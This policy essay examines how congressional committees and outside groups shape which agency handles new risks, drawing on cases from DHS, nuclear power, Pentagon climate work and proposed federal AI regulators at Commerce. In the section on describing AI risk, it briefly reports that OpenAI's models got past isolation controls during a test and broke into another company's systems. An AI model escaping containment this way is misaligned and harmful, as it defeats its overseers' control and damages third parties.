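The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003, combining all or part of 22 existing agencies. A year later, the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that its leaders had to appear before, and urged each chamber to choose one main committee for the department. The House made its Homeland Security Committee permanent in 2005, but other committees kept much of their old work, such as the transportation committee's oversight of the Coast Guard. In 2020 the Atlantic Council, a think tank, counted more than 90 overseers. Some other counts exceed 100, partly because people disagree about which groups to include.

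Congress merged the agencies but not the committees that oversaw them. Each committee had its own reason to keep overseeing its part of the department, even though this meant the department's leaders had to answer to all of them.

Congress may also have less influence over an agency when more committees oversee it. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin (2014) used a 2007–2008 survey of senior federal executives. More than 2,000 people responded, about a third of those invited. They answered questions about congressional oversight and rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over their agency. Executives rated Congress's influence lower relative to the White House's when more committees were involved. This was true both across agencies and among executives within the same agency, so differences between agencies do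 not fully explain it.

One plausible reason is that committees give conflicting instructions, which lets an agency choose among them or follow the president instead. Each committee may also leave the hard work of oversight to the others. But the study measured executives' perceptions, and it cannot rule out that more committees get involved in issues that presidents already dominate, such as terrorism.

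The finding has mixed implications for an agency head who wants autonomy. A risk that many committees share would bring more hearings, but Congress might control the agency less effectively. The agency could also be more exposed to the White House.

### The funding ceiling for the AI center

The Science Committee's bill for the AI center shows that an agency's supporters in Congress may be unable to give it as much as they want. The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Transformer estimates that the center had about $15 million in 2026, including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, so the bill would raise its funding by about a third if Congress appropriated the full amount.

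Roll Call reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase, according to FedScoop.

Transformer gives a different reason for the low figure. It reports that a procedural rule keeps bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. The rule reportedly stopped the larger funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But the House Science Committee's record of the meeting lists funding amendments by both Obernolte and Lofgren as withdrawn.

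The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the ceiling matters mainly when a bill needs a vote of the whole House. The House Majority Leader's *119th Congress Floor Protocols*, a set of guidelines for scheduling bills, works this way. Members can introduce bills that do not comply with it, but leaders expect a bill to comply before they schedule it. It is not clear that the $20 million ceiling comes from these protocols, but a limit of this kind would explain why Babin, the committee's chairman, did not want the higher figure he favored to "undermine future progress on the bill".

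The committee added duties more readily than money. Members voted by voice to add work on standards for AI agents, research on how to interpret AI systems, and assessments of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. But Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Members can claim credit for a new duty as soon as they add it, while funding depends on other committees.

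### Are turf disputes holding up AI laws?

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, cites a November New York Times report that turf battles between committees were slowing bipartisan efforts. Faisal goes further, blaming the delay on these fights rather than on policy.

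Committee jurisdiction does not seem to fully explain why the Great American AI Act failed. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page draft in June, combining rules for frontier models with limits on state AI laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed it within hours. Transformer attributes the draft's failure to the limits on state laws, which were too broad for most Democrats. That policy disagreement would have existed whichever committee took the lead.

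Turf may still have played a part. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither had a leadership role there, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Lofgren and Frank Pallone, two of the commission's co-chairs, held their seats on it because they were the senior Democrats on Science and on Energy and Commerce (Briefly's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* lists its members). They had reason to dislike a major bill on their committees' subjects that more junior members had negotiated, but that does not show that they opposed it for this reason.

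Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a single Senate committee on AI to cover subjects that now belong to several committees, including national security, jobs, children, elections and energy. In his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, he asks for the committee to start with the new Congress in January 2027. It would have members and leaders from both parties and could issue subpoenas. The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026) describes the aim as speeding up legislation.

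Whether it would do so depends on its powers. In his release, Gallego asks the committee to produce legislative recommendations. If it could not send bills to the floor, the existing committees would still write the laws and could still disagree about which agency should get the work. For example, Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a House select committee on global warming in 2007. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the select committee got the power to investigate but not to write bills. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came through Energy and Commerce.

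Gallego does not sit on the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much technology policy, so a select committee could give him a larger role. But Senator Ben Ray Luján, who does sit on Commerce, has also called for a select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). A theory that members always protect their committee's jurisdiction would not predict his position. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to pass AI safeguards quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

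### Do sponsors choose agencies that their committees oversee?

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If members of Congress give new work to agencies that their own committees oversee, the sponsors should sit on the committees that oversee that part of Commerce. These are mainly the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

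| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Sponsors' seats |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill introduced in July; Trahan has since put forward a revised version | Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff | Schiff does not sit on Senate Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft released on December 2 by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | None of the three sits on either House committee |

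Only the FRONTIER Act clearly fits. At least five of the original bill's six sponsors sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee or the Science Committee, including Obernolte, who sits on both. He had not formally joined the revised version by December 4, although Trahan said they were still talking.

The other two proposals count against a simple version of the theory, in which members choose a department that their own committee oversees. Schiff sits on the Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department, and Jacobs sits on Armed Services, which oversees the Pentagon, but neither chose those departments. Jacobs also sits on Foreign Affairs, which oversees Commerce's export controls, but her proposal concerns a different part of Commerce's work. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said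 they were seeking advice on the text "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction", as sponsors from outside those committees would need to do.

A simpler explanation for the choice of Commerce is that the AI center is already there. The center has staff who can test models and agreements with the companies that make them, so a sponsor who wants a regulator soon has a practical reason to build on it. The SAFE AI draft does so by letting the center require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Sponsors could instead have proposed a new agency, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar did with a Department of Artificial Intelligence, reported in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). No committee would have an established claim to such a department, so creating it could start the same kind of contest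 that Homeland Security did.

Committee seats may explain the design of a regulator better than the choice of department. Obernolte's bill in the Science Committee gives NIST's center research, standards and voluntary testing, the kind of work that committee has long overseen. The original FRONTIER Act, which went first to Energy and Commerce, instead gave rulemaking power to a new official. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) calls this official the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also license outside auditors and receive reports of incidents, including loss of control. Obernolte led both bills, so the difference does not come from sponsors with different views. It could come from the committees' different subjects or from a judgment that NIST should not be a regulator.

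The theory also fits Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. She co-sponsored a bill to authorize the center within NIST (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*). In October she released an AI safety framework that includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

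Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them and the parliamentarians will have to refer them again. That will allow a better test of King's account. If committee seats matter as much as it suggests, the versions that advance should be those that keep the work with agencies the committees' new leaders oversee, regardless of who first proposed them.

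## How do outsiders steer an issue to the agency they prefer?

Companies and campaign groups cannot assign a task to an agency, but they can influence which agency gets it by changing how people describe the problem. For example, officials will think of the Fire Office if exploding home batteries are called a fire hazard, and of the Products Bureau if they are called a defective product.

A *venue* is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as an agency, a congressional committee, a court or a state. *Venue shopping* is a group's search for a venue that is likely to decide an issue the way the group wants. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed this idea in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*.

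### How a new description changes the policy

Cairney (2011) explains in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium* that a few officials, legislators and companies can control an issue for decades if others accept their way of describing it, called a *policy image*. Baumgartner and Jones call this control a *policy monopoly*. Describing the issue as dull and technical helps protect the monopoly, because most people then stay away.

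A group that the monopoly excludes can try to persuade the monopoly's members or take the issue to another venue. To attract a new venue, the group describes the issue in a way that fits that venue's work. People there have different priorities, so they support different policies and spread the new description, which may attract a third venue. Policy can then change quickly after years of stability.

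Pesticides are one of their examples. Americans once saw pesticides mainly as a way to grow more food, and the Agriculture Department and the agriculture committees handled them. In 1957 two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly, and in 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a contaminated crop. Attention moved to health and the environment, and by the late 1960s environmental groups had found support in the courts, other agencies and the states. The new image of pesticides reflected the real failure of the campaigns as well as clever wording.

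### How nuclear power changed venues

The dispute over who should control nuclear technology began with disagreement about its purpose. In October 1945 the House sent its Military Affairs Committee a bill that the War Department had drafted. Some senators objected to doing the same because it would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon. The Senate set up a special committee instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it.

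The joint committee had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear matters and could see secret information that other committees could not. Together with the AEC and the electric utilities, it promoted nuclear power as cheap and clean. The AEC also regulated the plants it was promoting.

By the late 1960s, environmental groups, local activists and some nuclear scientists were describing nuclear power as a threat to safety and the environment. The new National Environmental Policy Act let them take that argument to court. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements instead of relying on the utilities' reports.

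Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, compared how long the government took to review applications to build reactors.

| Timing of the application | Average review |
|---|---|
| Permit issued before the ruling | 14 months |
| Application filed before the ruling, permit issued after | 40 months |
| Application filed after the ruling | 33 months |

Reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase. Benson cites a 1979 study by Linda Cohen in which regulators rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections that opponents raised at hearings. Cases with objections about preventing or containing accidents still took about 11 months longer. Cohen thought this was mainly because the regulators themselves were unsure about safety.

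Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its jurisdiction among committees that were less friendly to the industry. Both changes came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident did not cause them.

Opponents had help from inside the government. President Nixon appointed James Schlesinger to lead the AEC soon after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Schlesinger helped decide not to appeal the ruling and told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles.

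The new venues may have made reactors safer. Benson found that a 1 percent longer review for an operating license was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents later, though he could not show that the longer review caused the difference.

### Do groups choose venues strategically?

"Venue shopping" can be more experimental than the term suggests, because groups don't always compare all their options. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, found this in a study of Canadian forest campaigners. Groups also choose venues that suit their needs and identity. A group of lawyers, for example, might sue largely out of habit. Groups may also change venues because they have come to understand the problem differently. Pralle (2006), in *The “Mouse That Roared”*, a study of campaigns against lawn pesticides in Canadian towns, adds that changing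 venues can backfire.

*Shopping in the political arena* surveyed charter school advocates in three states and found that any venue already working on an issue tends to attract advocates. A group's request for a particular agency is therefore weak evidence that the group has compared the alternatives. Groups may ask for the AI center at Commerce because it already exists, which is probably why sponsors of AI bills did too.

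### Four ways to describe AI risk

Different descriptions of AI risk suggest different agencies. The responses in the table are guesses based on the work each agency already does.

| Description of the risk | Likely home | Likely first response |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, NSA | Find and fix software flaws |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Pursue companies that mislead or harm customers |
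| Trade and standards | Commerce Department | Measure models, write standards and control exports |
| Weapons | Defense and Energy departments | Run classified tests and restrict access |

None of these agencies is an obvious choice to handle all of loss of control, but each could take a limited part of it. In 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discusses the incident in a plan for strengthening cyber defenses. A September letter to Senate leaders, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, describes recent incidents as models "escaping human oversight".

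Both descriptions are accurate. The first points to agencies that already protect computer systems, but no agency has established responsibility for the problem in the second. OpenAI acknowledged that problem when it called the models' behavior misaligned and recommended better alignment and monitoring as well as better security.

### What have outside groups asked for?

The leading developers have mostly asked for federal rules, with Commerce in charge when they name an agency. OpenAI called for binding national regulation on September 9 (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Its requests include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI has also endorsed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according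 to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That bill would put the new regulator in Commerce.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

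In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the draft put Commerce in charge but required it to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would decide without deferring to the department. Anthropic thus chose two venues, an agency to oversee companies and a court to make the most serious decisions. Hashim attributes this to the company's experience with an administration that had targeted it. Commerce had blocked two of Anthropic's models earlier in the year.

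In the September letter, a broad coalition including AI safety groups, Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for binding standards set by the government instead of companies, and for mandatory independent audits. The coalition did not name an agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the letter, had welcomed the AI center's new name in 2025 and asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

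The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, commented on *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a framework that relied on private assessors and was apparently the first part of OpenAI's series. The institute argued that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. One group's comments cannot show what national security advocates in general want.

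These groups disagree less about which department should do the work than about how much power it should have.

### Two arguments for more AI testing at Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, has published two proposals to expand AI testing at the Commerce Department, each for a different reason.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that Commerce sponsor a laboratory that the government would fund and an outside organization would run. Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA under a similar arrangement. The new laboratory could pay more than the civil service, where the pay cap for most workers is often half of what new PhDs earn at AI companies. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, more than the AI center had in 2026.

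The proposal argues mainly from Commerce's own goals. It opens with international competition and notes that nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in President Trump's AI Action Plan involve the department. The laboratory would support standards, exports and export controls. It would also study security risks and how to understand and control AI systems, partly because companies are more likely to adopt systems that people understand.

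The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* instead proposes turning the AI center into "CAISI+", with a mandate focused on large-scale AI risks. CAISI+ would lead national work on AI safety and coordinate the response to a crisis.

Both proposals would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. But the first makes the testing look close to Commerce's mission, and Wilson's theory suggests this would make the department more willing to do it. Dunleavy's model also suggests Commerce would prefer the first proposal, because the department's leaders could set the laboratory's goals and leave daily management to someone else. The second would have Commerce lead on an open-ended risk. The difference may reflect different authors' views rather than a deliberate tactic.

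The export argument also has a drawback. If the laboratory found a serious danger in a popular American model, publishing the result could hurt the sales the laboratory was supposed to help. The laboratory's independence from Commerce might reduce this problem, but Commerce would still control its funding.

### Should the AI center leave Commerce?

In the summer of 2026, some lawmakers discussed moving the center from Commerce to the Energy, Defense or State department, two people familiar with the House Science Committee's talks told Transformer. Commerce's main mission is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with the center's work on safety. Critics had objected to a similar conflict between the AEC's two roles.

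Each of the other departments that could house the center fits a different description of the risk. The Energy Department has national security resources and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The Defense Department knows about military uses, and the State Department knows about diplomacy. A move to Defense would also give the Armed Services committees more influence over the center.

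Moving the center might replace one conflict of interest with another. Energy works with AI companies on supercomputers, and Defense is one of their customers. State may want allies to choose American technology over Chinese. Transformer's account also contains no sign that any of the three departments had asked for the center.

The bill that the Science Committee approved in June calls only for a study of whether to move the center from NIST to another part of Commerce or make it a separate agency within the department. Transformer did not expect the center to leave NIST soon.

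### Preemption as a choice of venue

Federal *preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It is partly a choice of venue because it takes decisions away from state legislatures, and sometimes from state courts. It could override the frontier AI laws that supporters of regulation have already won in California, New York and Illinois.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have preempted state AI laws for three years. The original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic went further in its own draft and tried to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of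 catastrophic risk. After criticism, the company promised to revise its preemption language.

The September letter asked Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go beyond it. Hashim and colleagues found that, as of December, none of the three major bills would preempt stronger state laws.

Companies have reasons to want preemption besides a friendlier venue. Following fifty sets of rules is expensive, and few states could match the federal government's access to secret information about threats. Preemption could also make a federal agency more willing to act, because the agency could not leave the problem to California and would probably get more of the blame for a disaster. But if the agency still did nothing, the states could not regulate in its place.

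Preemption may also move a dispute to a related subject rather than end it. The federal government claimed sole authority to regulate nuclear power, but in the 1980s states fought the industry over waste and electricity prices, and some refused to help with emergency plans. States could use child safety laws in a similar way for AI, since both the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have left those laws to them.

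### When the chosen agency is unwilling or dependent

Outsiders can choose an agency that does not want the task. Action on Smoking and Health chose the FDA in 1977, but the FDA refused to regulate cigarettes. The opponents of Calvert Cliffs did better because a statute allowed a court to order the AEC to act. A group with no legal means of forcing an agency to act may have to offer a limited task that the agency wants, as the national AI laboratory proposal does, even if the group cares more about the open-ended risk.

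A company may also prefer an agency that depends on its cooperation. When Commerce renamed the AI center in 2025, it said the center would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. The center tests models under voluntary agreements, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Companies may share more with an agency they don't fear, but the center risks losing their cooperation if it criticizes them.

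Even a mandatory test can leave companies with most of the control over release. Under the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the center would have to evaluate each model before release but could not stop the company from releasing it. If the center missed its deadline, the company could go ahead anyway.

Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and the center has two teams that each need six weeks per test. The teams could finish about 17 of the 20 tests, so three models would come out without a completed evaluation. If the companies released models twice as fast, 23 of 40 would come out without one. A company that wanted weak oversight could therefore support this requirement and oppose a larger budget for the center.

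There is no evidence that OpenAI had this in mind, and its September request for mandatory rules suggests that it wanted more than voluntary cooperation. Congress would still have to decide whether a company could release a model that failed its evaluation.

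## Why did the Pentagon take up climate change?

From 2008, the Defense Department planned for the effects of climate change on its bases, its operations and conflicts abroad. *Roll Call*'s "Defense Department Fights Climate Change on Two Fronts" (2013) suggested that perhaps no other agency had taken up adaptation as enthusiastically. But the department never took responsibility for reducing global emissions, and in 2025 a new secretary of defense ended much of its climate work.

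### How did retired officers' advice become law?

CNA, a nonprofit research organization with long ties to the Navy, asked eleven retired admirals and generals to study how climate change could affect national security over the next 30 to 40 years. In April 2007 they concluded that it was a "threat multiplier", meaning that drought, floods and food shortages could make unstable countries more unstable (CNA 2007). The term connected climate change to dangers the military already planned for. The group's chairman, former Army chief of staff Gordon Sullivan, also argued that commanders never have complete certainty and so should not wait for it from climate scientists.

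The officers wanted the department to plan for climate change, use less fuel in combat and check how rising seas and storms would affect its bases. They also wanted the country to help poorer nations adapt and to set long-term targets for cutting emissions.

The House approved a climate provision in its defense bill in May, about a month after the report came out (Siegel 2007, *Defense bill climate change language*), and the provision became law in January 2008. The officers had asked that the next Quadrennial Defense Review, a planning document the department then produced every four years, examine how well the military could "respond to the consequences of climate change". The law uses the same phrase, and most of the surrounding sentence is nearly identical, which is strong evidence that the report directly influenced the law.

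Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010) credits the provision to Senators John Warner, a Republican, and Hillary Clinton, a Democrat. Both sat on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, so they could give the Pentagon a climate task without going through the committees that handle pollution.

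Congress left out the national emissions targets but told military planners to work with allies on "climate mitigation strategies". The provision came with no money of its own and applied only to the first national security strategy, defense strategy and Quadrennial Defense Review written after it passed.

The campaign came partly from inside the department. *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (Gaffney, 2007) lists Sherri Goodman, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for environmental security, as the study's director. Some serving officers may have shared the retired officers' views but been less free to lobby for them.

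### From the 2010 review to the 2021 analysis

In the 2010 review, the department wrote that climate change might act as "an accelerant of instability or conflict" and could damage its bases. Erickson (2016), in *Climate Change and the Department of Defense*, attributes the change in policy mainly to President Obama's election and thinks the senators' effort achieved little without a president's support. But the 2008 law required the review to cover climate change whoever won the election. Obama's support better explains why the department kept working on the subject after the requirement ended.

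In November 2013 Obama ordered agencies to prepare for the effects of climate change. The Department of Defense published a plan the next year, and in January 2016 it turned the plan into standing duties with a directive, *Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience* (2016). The directive assigned work to fifteen officials or groups of officials. For example, the assistant secretary for logistics had to consider risks to supply routes, and regional commanders had to assess risks to US interests in their areas. The directive did not specify an amount of funding. Titley (2016), who had earlier led the Navy's climate task force, thought it might be the most meaningful climate document the department had released, as he wrote in *New Department of Defense Directive on Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience*.

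President Trump revoked Obama's order in March 2017, but the Department of Defense kept the directive and reissued it in August 2018 with the same title and a citation to the revoked order. Trump's first defense secretary, Jim Mattis, considered climate change a military concern. So did many members of the Republican-controlled Congress. In a 2017 defense law, Congress called climate change a direct threat to national security and asked for a list of the most vulnerable bases.

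In October 2018, Hurricane Michael wrecked much of Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Michigan Public's *Climate change is a risk to national security, the Pentagon says* (2021) shows a military police officer walking past one of the base's destroyed gates. Rebuilding was expected to cost about $5 billion.

President Biden ordered the next major step a week after taking office. His order required the Department of Defense's *Climate Risk Analysis* (2021), which came out that October, according to MilitarySpot's *DoD Analysis Highlights Geostrategic Risks of Climate Change* (2021). The analysis covered risks to the department's strategies, equipment and missions, and the department said it would prioritize funding for war games, exercises and studies on them. It also expected other countries' efforts to cut emissions to affect US defense interests, and treated those efforts as a factor in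 its planning rather than as its own responsibility.

### Did the department claim a bounded part of the problem?

In 2010 Amanda Dory, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said the Defense Department was "not the U.S. government lead for climate change" but could show leadership, according to the Wilson Center's *Climate Change and Energy in Defense Doctrine*.

Protecting bases is a task with fairly clear limits. The department can list its bases, survey their flood risk, raise its building standards and count how many bases keep working after a storm. It will have to repeat this work as the climate changes, but it can show what it has done.

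Conflict is more open-ended, because wars have many causes and nobody can count the wars that good planning prevented. The department dealt with this mainly by studying and planning for conflict, without promising to prevent it. It was also reluctant to build forces for the extra work it foresaw. Erickson reports that in guidance issued in January 2012, the department expected more disaster relief missions but did not make the capacity for them a priority. This is consistent with Dunleavy's view that senior officials would rather advise on a problem than take on the operations.

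The department's failure to take on the world's emissions is weak evidence that it avoided an open-ended risk, because it had no authority over power plants, cars or other countries. Its own emissions were only about 1 percent of the national total. It tried to use less fuel, but Scientific American reports that it worked on clean energy largely for strategic reasons. An army that burns less fuel needs fewer supply convoys, which enemies can attack. The Army and Navy later set targets for their own emissions under Biden.

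How the department discussed the causes of climate change is better evidence of a deliberate limit. In Erickson's account, it avoided the question of human responsibility during Obama's first term, although its 2014 review linked rising seas to greenhouse gases. Wilson advised agencies to avoid tasks that divide their supporters. By focusing on effects, the department could work with members of Congress who disagreed about the cause.

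### Money, mission, orders or advocacy?

A desire for a larger budget explains these events least well. *Broadening Horizons*, a study for the think tank CNAS (Carmen, Parthemore and Rogers 2010), found that many representatives of the military services saw their climate and energy requirements as unfunded mandates. If a base saved money on energy, the service spent the savings elsewhere, so the base's managers gained nothing directly. Even in fiscal 2023, when the president strongly supported the work, the department asked for only about $3.1 billion for climate-related programs, or 0.4 percent of its $773 billion request.

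Damage to bases did bring in much larger sums. A letter from Democratic lawmakers in Capitol Releases gives an Air Force estimate of nearly $9.7 billion to rebuild Andersen Air Force Base in Guam after a 2023 typhoon. But Congress can pay to repair a base without accepting that climate change made the storm worse, so the damage gave the department little financial reason to take up climate change. A budget motive is more plausible for particular equipment, since a service could cite melting Arctic ice to justify buying new ships.

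The department's mission helps explain why some services did more than others. Carmen and colleagues found that the Navy was the most active. It set up a climate task force in 2009 and published a five-year plan for the Arctic. The Air Force concentrated on fuel, because a $10 rise in the price of a barrel of oil added $619 million to its annual costs. The Army and Marine Corps were still at an early stage. All four services were under the same president and the same law, so neither can explain the difference.

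Carmen and colleagues' explanation is that the Navy could already see the Arctic ice melting, while the Army and Air Force had less visible evidence of how climate change would affect them. Operating in an ocean that is opening to ships is also close to the Navy's organizational essence. Carmen was a Navy commander, which may have made the study more favorable to the Navy, but the task force and the Arctic plan are documented.

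Advocacy by retired officers best explains the 2008 law, and presidential orders best explain the 2016 directive and the 2021 analysis. The department was mostly assigned these steps, so they are weak evidence of what it wanted. The Navy's task force is better evidence of an agency claiming a new risk, because the 2008 law did not require the Navy to create one. Enthusiasm also varied within the department. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Defense Review Boosts Case for National Climate Action* cites CNAS as seeing "lingering skepticism" among military professionals in 2010.

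### Why did the CIA's climate center close?

The CIA opened a small Center on Climate Change and National Security in September 2009, under Director Leon Panetta. Like the Pentagon, the agency chose a part of the problem close to its existing work. The center studied how rising seas, spreading deserts and migration might affect national security, and left climate science to others. Within weeks, Senator John Barrasso, a Republican, tried to block the center's funding.

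The CIA closed the center in 2012, when David Petraeus was director. It said its analysts would continue the work in an office that covered economic and energy issues, so the closure does not show that the agency abandoned the subject. Some demand for a dedicated group remained. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended an intelligence group on the effects of climate change that would use public sources and share most of its reports widely (Center for Climate and Security, 2012).

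Obama was president both when the center opened and when it closed, so a sympathetic president was not enough to save it. A change of director may have mattered more, but the CIA explained too little publicly to be sure. No law required the center, and a director could close it by moving a few analysts. The Pentagon's climate duties were harder to remove because they were spread across many offices and some concerned bases that would keep flooding.

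### What ended in 2025, and what continued?

*Pentagon starts purging 'climate change crap'* (Waldman, 2025) reported that the Pentagon canceled several climate studies in early March 2025, including some on whether a hotter planet could increase instability in Africa. The title quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon for scrapping climate studies* (Reuters, 2025) reported complaints that the decision ignored risks to bases and troops.

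In a March 17 memo to senior leaders (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth called climate change considerations "unrelated to the Department's mission". He told them to remove climate change from mission statements and leave climate initiatives out of the department's multiyear budget plan. But he explicitly allowed them to assess how weather affects operations, reduce weather-related risks and make bases more resilient. The next month, Navy Secretary John Phelan ended the Navy's Climate Action 2030 program, according to Axios' *From subs to bases, "climate change crap" has consequences for U.S. military* (2025).

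Hegseth's memo also ordered a review of the department's existing directives to bring them into line with it. The review put the 2016 directive at risk. The Department of Defense had reissued that directive on January 15, five days before Trump took office, with "climate change" still in its title.

| Part of the problem | The department's role by 2021 | After the 2025 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to bases | Assess risks and strengthen bases | Allowed as work on resilience |
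| Effects on training and operations | Include climate change in plans | Allowed as weather-related work |
| Conflict abroad | Run studies and war games | Several studies canceled |
| The department's own emissions | Use less fuel, mainly for military reasons | Navy climate program ended |
| The world's emissions | None | None |

Trump was president both when the department reissued its climate directive in 2018 and when Hegseth rejected the subject in 2025, so his general opposition to climate policy can't explain the difference by itself. Hegseth was much more hostile to the work than Mattis had been, and he used his authority over the department to stop it. An agency's claim to a risk can therefore depend as much on the agency's head as on the president.

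The work on bases also had better legal protection than the studies of conflict. In defense laws passed in 2018 and 2019, Congress defined "military installation resilience" and required plans for major bases to address it. The definition covers extreme weather and changes in environmental conditions but does not use the words "climate change". A defense secretary who rejected climate change as a concern would still have to prepare bases for floods. This legal duty was still in force in 2026, although the National Defense Strategy published that January did not mention climate change.

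Even a defense secretary who rejects climate policy has reason to protect bases, because a flooded runway is a military problem whatever caused the flood. The studies of conflict depended more on leaders who accepted that climate change was a security threat. Agency staff therefore have reason to connect a new risk to work that any leader would want, and to get that work into law while they have support.

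Limiting the work to weather may still make it less effective. Critics told Scientific American that Hegseth's exception for weather missed the point. If engineers design a seawall for the highest storm surge in a base's records and the sea then rises by 30 centimeters, the wall will be 30 centimeters too low for the same storm. To avoid this, engineers must be allowed to use projections of the future climate as well as records of past weather.

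## Why did the Defense Department give up space traffic management?

The Defense Department took on the parts of climate change that affected its own bases and operations, but it tried to hand over space traffic management, a well-defined job it already did. It predicted when objects in orbit might collide and warned the satellites' owners, including companies and foreign governments. In June 2018 President Trump gave the Commerce Department the job of warning civil operators, but Commerce's system was still a pilot in late 2026.

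### How did the military come to warn everyone?

Collision warning starts with radars and telescopes that record where objects are. Computers use these observations to estimate each object's orbit and store the results in a catalog. They then project the orbits a few days ahead and look for *conjunctions*, events in which two objects may pass dangerously close to each other. The owner of a threatened satellite gets a warning and decides whether to move it. Keeping track of objects in this way is called *space situational awareness*. *Space traffic management* is broader and can include rules about who has to move.

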